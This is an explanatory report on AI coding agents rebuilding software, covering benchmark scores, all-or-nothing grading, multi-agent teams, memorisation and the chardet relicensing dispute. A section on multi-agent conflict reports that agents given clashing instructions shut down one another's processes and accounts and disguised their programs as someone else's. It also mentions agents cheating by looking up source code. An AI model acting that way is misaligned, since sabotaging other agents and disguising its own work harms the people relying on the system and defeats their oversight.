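Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small utilities. When they failed on other programs, they usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

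Scores on the current leaderboard are not comparable with these figures. Epoch AI has dropped the small, easy programs, which lowers a model's score, and kept 15 medium and large ones. The medium programs now have a token budget ten times as large, which could raise scores. Agents have to write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and get three attempts at each version. The leaderboard also stops each attempt after seven days, so it would have cut off the 19-day run.

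A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) thought MirrorCode was too easy because most of its programs are collections of small, standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time and which have many examples in the training data. A toolkit with 40 separate commands fits that description fairly well, and the failures on large programs are consistent with the objection. But the set also includes interpreters, whose parts depend more on one another. Results for each type of program would test the objection better than the overall solve rate.

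### Building from a written specification

ProgramBench and MirrorCode let the agent run the original program whenever it is unsure how something should work. Most people who want new software have no such program to provide. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, gives the agent only a requirements document, a list of the commands and functions that the tests will use, and an empty folder. The agent never sees the tests. The 17 tasks are derived from existing open-source projects, with the names changed and access to the original code blocked.

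A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra running in Codex solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 running in OpenCode, another coding tool, solved 14. The weakest combinations solved one task. No combination solved the task of building a navigation filter, which estimates position and movement from sensor readings, although the best attempt passed 316 of its 320 tests.

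Zero2Repo's tasks are much smaller than Anthropic's compiler or Cursor's browser. GPT-6 Astra completed all 17 in 4 hours and 13 minutes, an average of 15 minutes and less than $5 per task. The high scores don't show that a reference program is no help, because Zero2Repo tested newer models than MirrorCode did at launch, and its targets were probably much easier.

NL2Repo-Bench is older and covers only Python. People wrote specifications for 104 projects, and the agent has to build each one in an empty folder. Before grading, the benchmark restores the original project's tests and packaging (the files needed to install the software), so an agent can get credit for a project that would not install as delivered. Zero2Repo also requires the agent to get the packaging right.

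FrontierSWE allows far more time, up to 20 hours for each of its 17 tasks. Experts chose the tasks, which are open-ended engineering and research problems with hidden grading. Its runs are closer in length to the big demonstrations than Zero2Repo's are, but its tasks go beyond rebuilding programs. Yang and colleagues point out that relying on experts makes such a benchmark expensive to extend.

### Why the scores differ so much

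Claude Opus 4.7 resolved none of the tasks in ProgramBench but solved 56% of those in MirrorCode. In both benchmarks, agents must rebuild programs without the source code, and only a perfect result counts. The difficulty of the programs may explain some of the gap. The scoring rule, the budget, the feedback and the agent's decision to stop also have large effects on the results.

#### One mistake in 200 tests

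One Zero2Repo task is to build a program that reads settings files and lets users choose how it converts decimal numbers. If a user chooses Python's exact `Decimal` type, the text 0.1 must become exactly 0.1.

Suppose an agent's program converts the text "0.1" to an ordinary floating-point number before converting it to a `Decimal`. Computers store ordinary floating-point numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so the result begins 0.1000000000000000055. If two of 200 hidden tests check this conversion, the program passes 198 tests, or 99%, but the agent still scores zero for the task in Zero2Repo.

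If an agent rebuilds ten programs and makes one mistake in each that causes 1% of the tests to fail, its average pass rate is 99%. ProgramBench would count all ten tasks as "almost resolved" and none as "resolved".

Something close to this happened in Zero2Repo, where GPT-6 Astra solved three more tasks in Codex than in OpenCode but passed almost the same share of hidden tests in both. The averages below come from the published results for each task.

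| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 of 17 (88%) | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 of 17 (82%) | 99.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 of 17 (71%) | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 of 17 (65%) | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 of 17 (59%) | 99.3% |

Some entries rank differently on the two measures. Opus 5.5 solved two more tasks than GPT-6 Astra when both ran in OpenCode, but it passed a slightly smaller share of the tests.

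All-or-nothing scoring also makes progress look sudden. Suppose a program has to follow 100 rules, and the agent has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 97%, the agent builds a perfect program about 5% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A small improvement in per-rule accuracy can therefore move a model from near the bottom of a leaderboard to near the top.

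There are still good reasons for strict scoring. A single failed test may point to a fundamental flaw, and programs can pass many easy tests without being useful. A dummy program passed 18.5% of ProgramBench's tests before the team filtered out weak ones. But under all-or-nothing scoring, a program with a mistake in a rarely used date command gets the same score as one that won't start. The critic of ProgramBench suggested giving important tests more weight, but someone would have to decide which tests are important. Zero2Repo avoids that decision by publishing both the solve rate and the number of tests passed on each task.

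#### Budgets and early stopping

Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task in ProgramBench, compared with $251 for gotree in MirrorCode. ProgramBench's limits were not the main reason for the low spending, since the agent submitted its program before reaching a limit in 98.1% of runs. The researchers concluded that the limits had not held the models back. The exception was Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 29 of 200 tasks.

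An agent that stops early might have been able to do more. On ProgramBench, GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task, and wrote nearly all of its code in a single step. ProgramBench agents see none of the tests, so they have to decide when the program is finished. Anthropic and Lin both found that agents are bad at this. MirrorCode agents can see from failing tests that they have more to do. Restarting the agent each time it stops might raise ProgramBench scores considerably without any change to the model.

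In Zero2Repo, 172 of the 306 runs failed, and 51 of those never received full test results. The agent reached the two-hour limit in 28 of them and quit without submitting its work in 19. These runs score zero even if the program was nearly complete. Of the 121 failures with full results, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests.

#### Harness and luck

Zero2Repo scores need to be reported with the harness as well as the model, because the differences between harnesses are as large as the gaps between many of the models. In OpenCode, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from OpenAI, passed 96% of the tests for a tool that manages large files. It passed only 30% of them in Codex, although it solved more tasks overall there.

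Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each combination had only one scored run per task. The same agent might succeed on a second attempt or make a different small mistake. MirrorCode's leaderboard averages three attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of chance, but many more attempts would be expensive because each can have a budget of up to 10 billion tokens.

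## Whether more agents produce a better program

Cursor used about 2,000 agents for its browser and embedding-shapes used one agent, but the projects differed in too many other ways to show how many agents a build needs.

Extra agents can work on separate features at the same time. Each starts with an empty context window, and one may check something that another overlooked. But an agent or a person then has to merge their work, two agents may build the same thing, and every agent uses tokens to read about the project before contributing. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) measured this tradeoff by giving the same model the same tasks with and without subagents.

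### One agent against a team

The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo-Bench, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. Codex worked alone in the single-agent runs, while in the team runs an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate parts of the job to subagents when useful. The main agent decided how many subagents to start, with up to 20 running at once, and what they should do. The agents all worked in the same folder, whereas each of Carlini's agents had its own copy of the code.

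A run ended when the main agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The researchers saved the program every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each saved version, so they could compare the set-ups after equal time or equal spending as well as at the end. The scores below are the average share of hidden tests passed. The costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for all three OpenAI models.

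| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02, 27 minutes | 70.6%, $11.56, 19 minutes | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69, 39 minutes | 77.4%, $18.32, 40 minutes | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77, 18 minutes | 71.0%, $5.52, 24 minutes | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50, 61 minutes | 84.2%, $14.30, 52 minutes | 2.6 |

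The teams scored about 1 to 5 points higher on average than the lone agents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These gains are small compared with the effect of luck on a single task. When the researchers repeated a ProgramBench run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same task changed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the repeat changed whether the team or the lone agent scored higher. Averaging over 30 tasks removes much of this noise, and the teams' average was higher with every model. But more than half of the largest average gain comes from one program, hush, on which the lone agent scored 13% and the team 88%. The median gain with that model was 1.5 points.

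At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as a team. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent passed 68% of the tests on average after spending $3, when the teams did not yet have a working program. It stayed ahead at every budget up to about $23.

The teams were faster on NL2Repo-Bench, where they passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the lone agent. Those tests check each part of a library separately, so a subagent's finished part can score immediately. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has connected the parts. The team's main agent typically wrote the connecting file after 11.6 minutes, while the lone agent wrote it after 9.0.

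Using a cheaper model for the subagents did not help. When the subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token, teams scored roughly 2 points lower than a single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. On NL2Repo-Bench, the main agent's tokens alone cost 1.6 times as much as an entire single-agent run, so the team would have cost more even if the subagents had been free. Cursor saved money by using cheaper models for the workers on its SQLite build because the workers wrote the code.

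### One programmer and a group of testers

GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents did almost no programming in these teams. In one round of the 30 ProgramBench tasks, the main agents started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote code for the product. The others ran the reference program and reported how it behaved. If the benefit came from this testing, a single agent that tested more should get much of the same benefit for less money.

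Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to the lone agent's prompt on hard ProgramBench tasks. It told the agent to try every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing any code, record the results, and check all of them before finishing. The effect was large on atlas, a tool for managing database structure.

| Set-up on atlas | Hidden tests passed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
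| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, told to probe the reference program | 75% | $3.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 77% | $31.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88% | $4.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | 90% | $11.70 |

Across 16 hard tasks, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 6.7 points on average and its cost by half. Subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost.

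The researchers read 17 of the lone agent's runs to see why it needed the reminder. It always stopped right after one of its own checks passed, and some of those checks were poor. For skeema, a database tool, the agent never connected to a working database. For gittype, a typing game, it combined normal output and error messages before comparing its program with the original, so it didn't notice that its error messages went to the wrong place. That mistake caused more than 50 hidden tests to fail.

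However, the instruction made little difference with the two newer models, or with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. NL2Repo-Bench has no reference program, so the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification. The agent's scores fell on all four tasks they tried.

In another experiment, a team's advantage over a lone agent disappeared when the agents could run some of the tests themselves. On sqlparse, an NL2Repo-Bench task, a lone agent passed 72% of the hidden tests and a team passed 82%. When the agents could run 93 of the task's 461 tests while working, both set-ups passed about 87% of the remaining tests. A project that already has a good test suite may therefore gain less from a team than these benchmarks suggest.

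#### Whether newer models need less help

On the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the newest model's tendency to work longer and check more before it stops. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, likewise argue that a stronger model gains less from working in a team.

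These averages can't settle whether teams are becoming less useful, because most tasks had only one run per set-up with the newer models. Ten of the 16 tasks came from the original random sample, and on those the median gain rose with each newer model, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. The average gain across all 16 tasks fell partly because the researchers had added tasks such as atlas and gittype, on which the oldest model stopped far too early. It also fell because of one mistake on quinn, a networking library, where one of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. The team finished that task 28 points below the lone agent.

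Results also differ on which tasks benefit most from more agents. In the random sample, the gains on ProgramBench were largest for hard programs. Samway and colleagues ran their own team of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones.

### When neither side may stop early

A team can look better than a lone agent simply because the lone agent stopped too soon. In a further experiment, the harness prompted both the lone agent and the team to continue each time they stopped, for up to 20 hours. It also instructed the team to use subagents aggressively and give each one its own module. These subagents did write code. The table gives the final results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

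| Program | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| delta, which displays differences between files | 75.2% after 20 hours and $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours and $1,201 |
| lightningcss, which shrinks style sheets | 77.1% after 18.2 hours and $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours and $269 |
| solar, a compiler for the Solidity language | 66.4% after 8.4 hours and $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours and $73 |

On delta, the team did better than the lone agent even at equal cost. When the team had spent $260, it passed 84% of the tests, almost 9 points more than the lone agent. The researchers picked delta because the lone agent had done worst there and the team had gained most, so the difference would probably be smaller on a typical program.

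On solar, the team's main agent broke its own work by adding a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a pattern found in every line that imports another file. The 27 tests it then ran all passed because each was a one-line program. Two repeat runs lost fewer tests this way but still ended below the lone agent. The problem may not be general, because a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents beat a single one on solar by 10 points, at 1.6 times the cost.

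#### Fresh sessions

The researchers also used the extended runs to compare fresh and resumed sessions directly, a comparison missing from Anthropic's accounts of its harnesses. They took the lone agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when its progress had slowed, and continued the work in two ways. One agent kept its conversation, with automatic summaries. The other started with an empty conversation every three hours, much as in Huntley's restart loop.

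The fresh sessions made more progress than the resumed agent in the first hour on all three programs, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their lead was usually under a point, and the resumed agent later caught up in all but one case.

The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent's notes listed one open problem, the colouring of program code, and 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the reference program dealt with it, although it accounted for only one of the 173 failing tests. Two fresh agents read the manual, tried many different features and passed 19 and 48 more tests within an hour. At $153 of total spending, the two series of fresh sessions scored 92% and 89%, the resumed agent scored 83%, and a team that had started from nothing scored 90%. On this program, clearing a single agent's conversation improved its score about as much as using a team would have.

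#### Code in many files

Fresh sessions did not eliminate the team's lead over the lone agent on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lone agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had produced 22 files. Of the three explanations that Lyu and colleagues considered, only modular code was consistent with the remaining lead. However, teams broke working code more often than lone agents did, so modules did not make their code safer to change.

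This explanation has weaker evidence than the other two because the researchers only observed the difference. On lightningcss the lone agent also used a single file, yet it tied with the team. Across 20 shorter builds, a team's advantage had almost no correlation (0.10) with having more files than the lone agent. When the researchers gave a lone agent the team's instruction to divide the work into modules, but no subagents, this produced at most a quarter of the team's four-hour lead on delta.

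### Teams of a thousand

Teams of 20 are small by the standards of late 2026. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, the model can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents" and work on loosely defined engineering problems for days. The page doesn't connect that number with a particular project.

The model's best-known software build is the operating system that Rakt and TechRadar reported in November. An operating system built "from scratch" in eight days could be anything from a kernel that starts up and prints a message to a system that runs a web browser. Suiche's agent took only 38 minutes to build a kernel that could start. Assessing the system properly would require the code, the instructions, the material the agents started from and a list of programs it can run, none of which the product page includes. Even a very capable system would not show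 that the build needed so many agents, unless fewer agents had tried the same job and failed.

The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to examine because Martin describes how the agents shared the work. The lead agent was prompted to split the problem and assign the parts, and the 999 helpers were prompted to expect work from the lead and ask about unclear tasks. Each agent wrote on its own branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) and asked to merge finished proofs into the main version, where an automatic grader checked them.

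The agents coordinated through a shared PostgreSQL database using SQL, which Claude could already use well. A database can handle many simultaneous changes because it groups related steps into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim the same lemma at once, a properly written transaction lets only one succeed. Carlini used lock files to prevent duplicate claims among 16 agents.

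In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The September team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. The November team had only the database and general-purpose tools, but its model was newer and people had supplied the milestones. It finished about nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens. The model, starting material and tools had all changed, so the speedup can't be attributed to the number of agents alone.

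#### Why proofs divide more easily

Suppose theorem C follows from lemmas A and B. Once someone has written the exact statements of all three in Lean, one agent can prove C assuming A and B are true, while two others prove A and B. If Lean accepts all three proofs, together they prove C. The agent working on C does not need to know how the others proved their lemmas, and a clumsy proof of A does no harm to C.

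Program modules rarely have such complete descriptions. A module can pass its own tests and still be too slow, change data that another module relies on, or require that data in a different form. Malis found about 10,000 mismatched connections when he tried to join the separately translated pieces of PostgreSQL. Lyu and colleagues saw a smaller case when a team of agents rebuilt the programming language Lua, with each subagent writing one library. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's call stack, its record of which functions are running, and no agent had the job of providing it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the lone agent passed and the team failed.

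Proofs can still fail where one agent's work depends on another's. If the lead states a lemma that is false or too weak for the next step, the helper's effort is wasted. The definitions also have to be right, because every proof depends on them. In the November run, people supplied the definitions and the 60 main statements, which removed much of the risk.

### How agents get in one another's way

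A larger team also has more ways to fail. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that built a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each team had 12 hours and a shared forum and repository. Some teams organised themselves, some had prescribed roles and some had an agent as chief executive. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people.

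The models differed more in how they combined their work. Teams of 80 agents submitted 876 sets of changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged only a small share. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that often worked on the same files and still merged most of what they wrote.

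Carlini also used Opus 4.6, and his 16 agents managed to merge their work. He had fewer agents, and each had to resolve conflicts before its changes could enter the shared code. He also supplied hundreds of separate failing tests, while the game builders had to agree on what to make.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another trial, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Ten copies that make the same assumption provide little more checking than one, which weakens one of the main reasons for adding agents.

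Conflicting instructions had worse effects. The researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes and accounts, and some disguised their programs as someone else's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a software build, two planners working separately could give such contradictory orders by accident.

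### When extra agents pay

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that parallel work will become too valuable to ignore as tasks get longer. If a job takes a lone agent a month, finishing it in a few days may be worth paying several times as much. The savings are much smaller on the short benchmark tasks. On NL2Repo-Bench, a team saved about seven minutes and cost $8.54 more than a lone agent, or roughly $70 for each hour saved. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, a team cost over $12 more and saved no time.

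Large teams are best suited to jobs with many parts that agents can check separately, such as proving lemmas, fixing independent failing tests or searching for security flaws. In one such search, Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents share a forum, and they found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Separate agents without a forum found 21 flaws using about a quarter of the tokens, but they were told to search only the core code. Within that code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The forum group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

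For a tightly connected program, it is better to start with a single agent, give it tests it can run, and open a fresh session when progress slows. A team can take over if these measures stop working and the remaining faults are worth the cost of fixing. When Lyu and colleagues tried this handover on lightningcss, each extra point cost $16 with a new single agent and $74 with a new team. On delta, new single agents raised the number of passing tests only from 709 to 719 in three hours. One new team reached 791, and another reached 747 but then left an unresolved merge conflict in the main file, and its final program did not build.

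## What "from scratch" means for well-known software

Most of the large builds recreate a kind of program that already exists, often with public source code. Their makers still describe many of them as "from scratch", a phrase that can make five different claims:

- The agents started with an empty folder.
- The product uses no outside libraries.
- The agents had no internet access.
- Nobody copied existing source code.
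- Whoever wrote the code had no knowledge of existing implementations.

The table applies these claims to two of the builds and to a typical benchmark task. A dash marks a missing answer.

| Claim | Anthropic's C compiler | FastRender | A ProgramBench task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | No compiler code of its own, but tests and open-source programs to compile | Not entirely, since the JavaScript engine came from an earlier project of Lin's | No source code, but the original program, its documentation and some sample files |
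| No outside libraries | Only Rust's standard library, though it relied on GCC for some steps | No | Only packages already on the machine |
| No internet | Yes | — | Yes |
| No copied source | Disputed | No clear case of copying, apart from the libraries | The agent can't read the original but may remember it |
| No knowledge of existing versions | No | No | Very unlikely |

Even the claim about the folder can be hard to settle. A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the folder used by Carlini's agents held the source code of several other C compilers, including a small one called chibicc, as test programs for the new compiler to compile. The commenter also reported that the new compiler behaved like chibicc in about 30 unusual cases. These similarities don't prove that the agents took ideas from chibicc, but an agent normally has to read some of a program's code to find out why it won't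 compile. Logs of the files the agents opened would be better evidence.

ProgramBench prevents this by withholding the source code. The task instructions reproduced in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) also forbid the agent to find existing source code, install the original tool or wrap it in a new program, though instructions cannot remove what the model learned in training.

### Clean rooms

Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation", explaining that Claude had no internet access while writing it. Lawyers and engineers usually mean something stricter.

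Copyright protects a program's code but not its function. A company may therefore write its own version of a rival's program, but it may later have to show that it didn't copy the code. Compaq faced this problem in 1982, when it wanted to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer. Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that one team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and another team then wrote a new BIOS from it.

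According to *The Chardet Controversy*, a post on open-source lawyer Heather Meeker's website, the second team must have no access to the original code. Then, if part of the new program resembles the old one, the programmers can say they never saw the original and the resemblance must have another cause.

Using a model trained on public source code removes that assurance. The model takes the place of the second team, but its training data probably included the original, along with modified copies and discussions of how it works. Cutting off the internet during the build doesn't change this. It's also hard to check what a particular model was trained on, because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

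Many human programmers would fail the same test. Lattner says he learned from GCC while building Clang, and he finds it ridiculous to criticise Claude for learning from earlier compilers. This is a good defence of the compiler, but not of the term "clean room", which means the programmers had not seen the original.

### How much models remember

A model can produce code similar to an existing program without having memorised it, just as two programmers who each write a function to reverse a list may produce nearly the same lines. A test for memorisation therefore needs a comparison with material outside the model's training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately bad test that has a model repeat the opening of a Wikipedia article. The model does this equally well for articles in its training data and articles written later, so its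 success is not evidence of memorisation.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for code in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They took functions from the later training data of four open models and compared each model with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on that data. They gave both versions the start of each function to complete. A coding agent then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten inputs, and a completion counted as equivalent if it behaved like the original on at least 80% of them.

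For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and the data, only the later version reproduced the behaviour, and its code looked too different for a text comparison to flag. Suppose a shop's program gives a 7% discount on every 13th order, numbers nobody could guess from the function's name. If a model trained on the program writes a function with the same numbers but different variable names and structure, it has memorised the rule, even though few lines match.

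These rates can't be applied directly to a whole compiler. The models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the 32-billion version of one model memorised 20% to 70% more than its 7-billion version, so the best current models may memorise more. Memorisation was also more common for functions with many similar versions in the training data, and functions from famous programs probably have many. But the models were completing short functions and were given the real code that came just before them, which an agent rebuilding a program doesn't have.

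The study does show that a text search can't rule out memorisation. Shape of Code at first suspected that Anthropic's compiler was pieced together from existing ones, but a search for some of its comments found no matches. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but Claude could still have rewritten remembered logic in Rust. Lattner thinks Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of GCC and LLVM. The compiler's internal code uses LLVM terms such as `GetElementPtr` and `Mem2Reg`, and he mentions reports that some of its standard headers and utility code closely resemble existing files.

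#### Writing in a different language

Yang and colleagues tried to make recall harder in ProgramBench by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original program's. Agents that mainly reproduced memorized source code should then score lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

The improvements may have come from a better choice of language. Under the new rule, the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at choosing the language that suits them. The rule may also have pushed the Opus models into a language that suited them less, which could explain their opposite result. The trial is therefore evidence against simple recitation, but it can't rule out remembered algorithms, which a model can express in any language.

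The finished programs did not look like copies either. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. In the trial with internet access, looking up the source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the runs that the judges flagged for cheating. Agents would have had less reason to look up the code if they could already reproduce it from memory.

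#### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Epoch AI checked the programs in MirrorCode for signs that models had memorised them. Models successfully rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. It expects the same abilities to carry over to code models have never seen.

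The successes are better evidence than the failures. They suggest that a model can rebuild a program without being able to recite it, although a check for matching text alone would miss the kind of memory that Meeus and colleagues found. The failures show that memory isn't enough, but it may still help.

Suppose MirrorCode had six large programs that a model had memorised and six equally difficult ones that it had not. If the model solved three of the memorised programs and one of the others, the results would fit Epoch AI's description, because the model would have failed on some programs it remembered and succeeded on one it did not. Yet memory would have tripled its success rate.

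A fair comparison must also account for difficulty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes results in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The hardest program was ruff, a widely used tool that checks and formats Python code. A popular program is more likely to appear many times in the training data, but it may also have more features to rebuild.

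### Recall or engineering

Some programmers regard these builds as mostly recall and translation. Lattner's review partly supports this view. He found nothing new in the compiler's design, which resembled a competent textbook implementation. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture, so the agents didn't have to discover it through months of trial and error.

Others point out that knowing how a compiler works is very different from having a working one. A Hacker News commenter argues that most earlier C compilers were written in C, and that Rust's strict memory rules require a different structure. The agents could have learned general methods from older compilers, as a student does from a course, but they couldn't translate the code line by line.

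Shape of Code illustrates how hard it is to get every part right at once. If an agent writes each file correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all 351 files of the compiler are correct is less than one in a quadrillion. Even at 99% per file, it is only 2.9%. The odds improve greatly if the agent can test one group of files at a time. At 90% per file, a group of 11 is entirely correct about 31% of the time, so 13 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct version. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a test can identify the correct version, but it still shows why even an agent with very good recall would have a lot of testing and repair to do.

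Malis's work on PostgreSQL is stronger evidence because his agents had the complete source code and didn't need to remember anything. His third attempt still collapsed when thousands of connections between the rewritten pieces did not match. Similarly, Carlini found that earlier Claude models could not build a compiler that compiled Linux, though they had presumably trained on the same public compilers. His agents also never matched GCC's method for producing compact 16-bit code, though that method is public too.

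None of this shows that the agents would have done as well without their knowledge of existing software. Training most likely supplied the C compiler's overall design and many of its algorithms, while the tests and two weeks of repairs made them work together.

The two positions lead to different predictions about unfamiliar software. If agents rely mainly on recall, they should do much worse on a program with no public counterpart, even if it is no larger and its tests are equally good. If most of the work is fitting parts together and debugging them, the program's size and the quality of its tests should matter more than its familiarity.

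Researchers could measure how much an agent's success depends on knowing the original software by making enough changes to a well-known program and having agents rebuild the altered version. For example, they might change the data tool jq so that it sorts text by length instead of alphabetically. An agent that relied on memory would tend to restore alphabetical order wherever it had not checked how the altered version behaves.

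### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, what a model remembers became an issue in a licence dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use and change a library but requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard had maintained it for more than a decade.

The LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) explains that changing a project's licence usually requires consent from everyone who has contributed code. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change chardet's licence if he could (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

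In 2026 Blanchard had Claude Code rewrite the library and released the result as chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. He specified the design and reviewed every part, so this wasn't an autonomous build. Pilgrim had left public life on the internet in 2011 but returned to object. He argued that the new version wasn't a clean-room implementation, because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that they had no right to change the licence.

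Blanchard agreed that there had been no clean room, but replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from the old, which he could show directly. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on code licensed under the LGPL or GPL. The new version was at most 1.29% similar to the previous one according to a plagiarism detector, whereas other releases had typically been 80% to 93% similar.

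The low score is good evidence against copied text. But Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, and most people would still say it derived from the original. Willison adds that Claude was very likely trained on chardet, and that the plan for the rewrite shows Claude consulting one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties.

Some evidence also suggests that Claude did more than rephrase the old code. A reader of Corbet's article cited release notes that describe the new version as 30 times faster and report a rise in accuracy from 88.2% to 98.1%. A close translation would be unlikely to improve that much, although the figures can't show where the new methods came from.

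Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that the new version had to stay under the LGPL. He noted that nobody had identified any protected material from the old code that survived in the new. *The Chardet Controversy* says his analysis of the copyright question is probably right, though neither opinion is legally binding. On this view, critics of a rebuild have to find specific copied material, and showing that the programmer or the model knew the original isn't enough.

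Part of the anger was about how Blanchard released the rewrite and had little to do with how Claude wrote the code. He presented it as an independent work but released it as the next version of chardet, with the same name and the same interface for other programs. Corbet thought a new library called "detectchar" would have caused much less controversy.

The rewrite also raised the question of who, if anyone, owns code written by AI. Authors enforce licences through copyright, so if no one holds copyright in the new code, no one can enforce the MIT licence's requirement to include a copyright notice. Blanchard later avoided the issue by switching to 0BSD, a licence without that requirement. Losing copyright would matter much more to a company that sells its software, or to a project that relies on the LGPL to keep modified versions open, than to a project that allows almost any use.

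Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found both sides credible. He expects well-funded lawsuits once agents start rebuilding companies' private software. Such a rebuild could come closer to a real clean room than the chardet rewrite did. If the source code had never been public, the model would probably not have trained on it, and the agents would have to work from the program's behaviour and documentation.

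## Regressions, code quality and the size a build can reach

As a program grows, an agent has more existing code to break. Late in the work on Anthropic's compiler, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini judged that the compiler, at 100,000 lines, had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". Anyone hoping to build a larger program by running more agents for longer would need to know whether such a limit exists and what sets it.

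### How a build stalls

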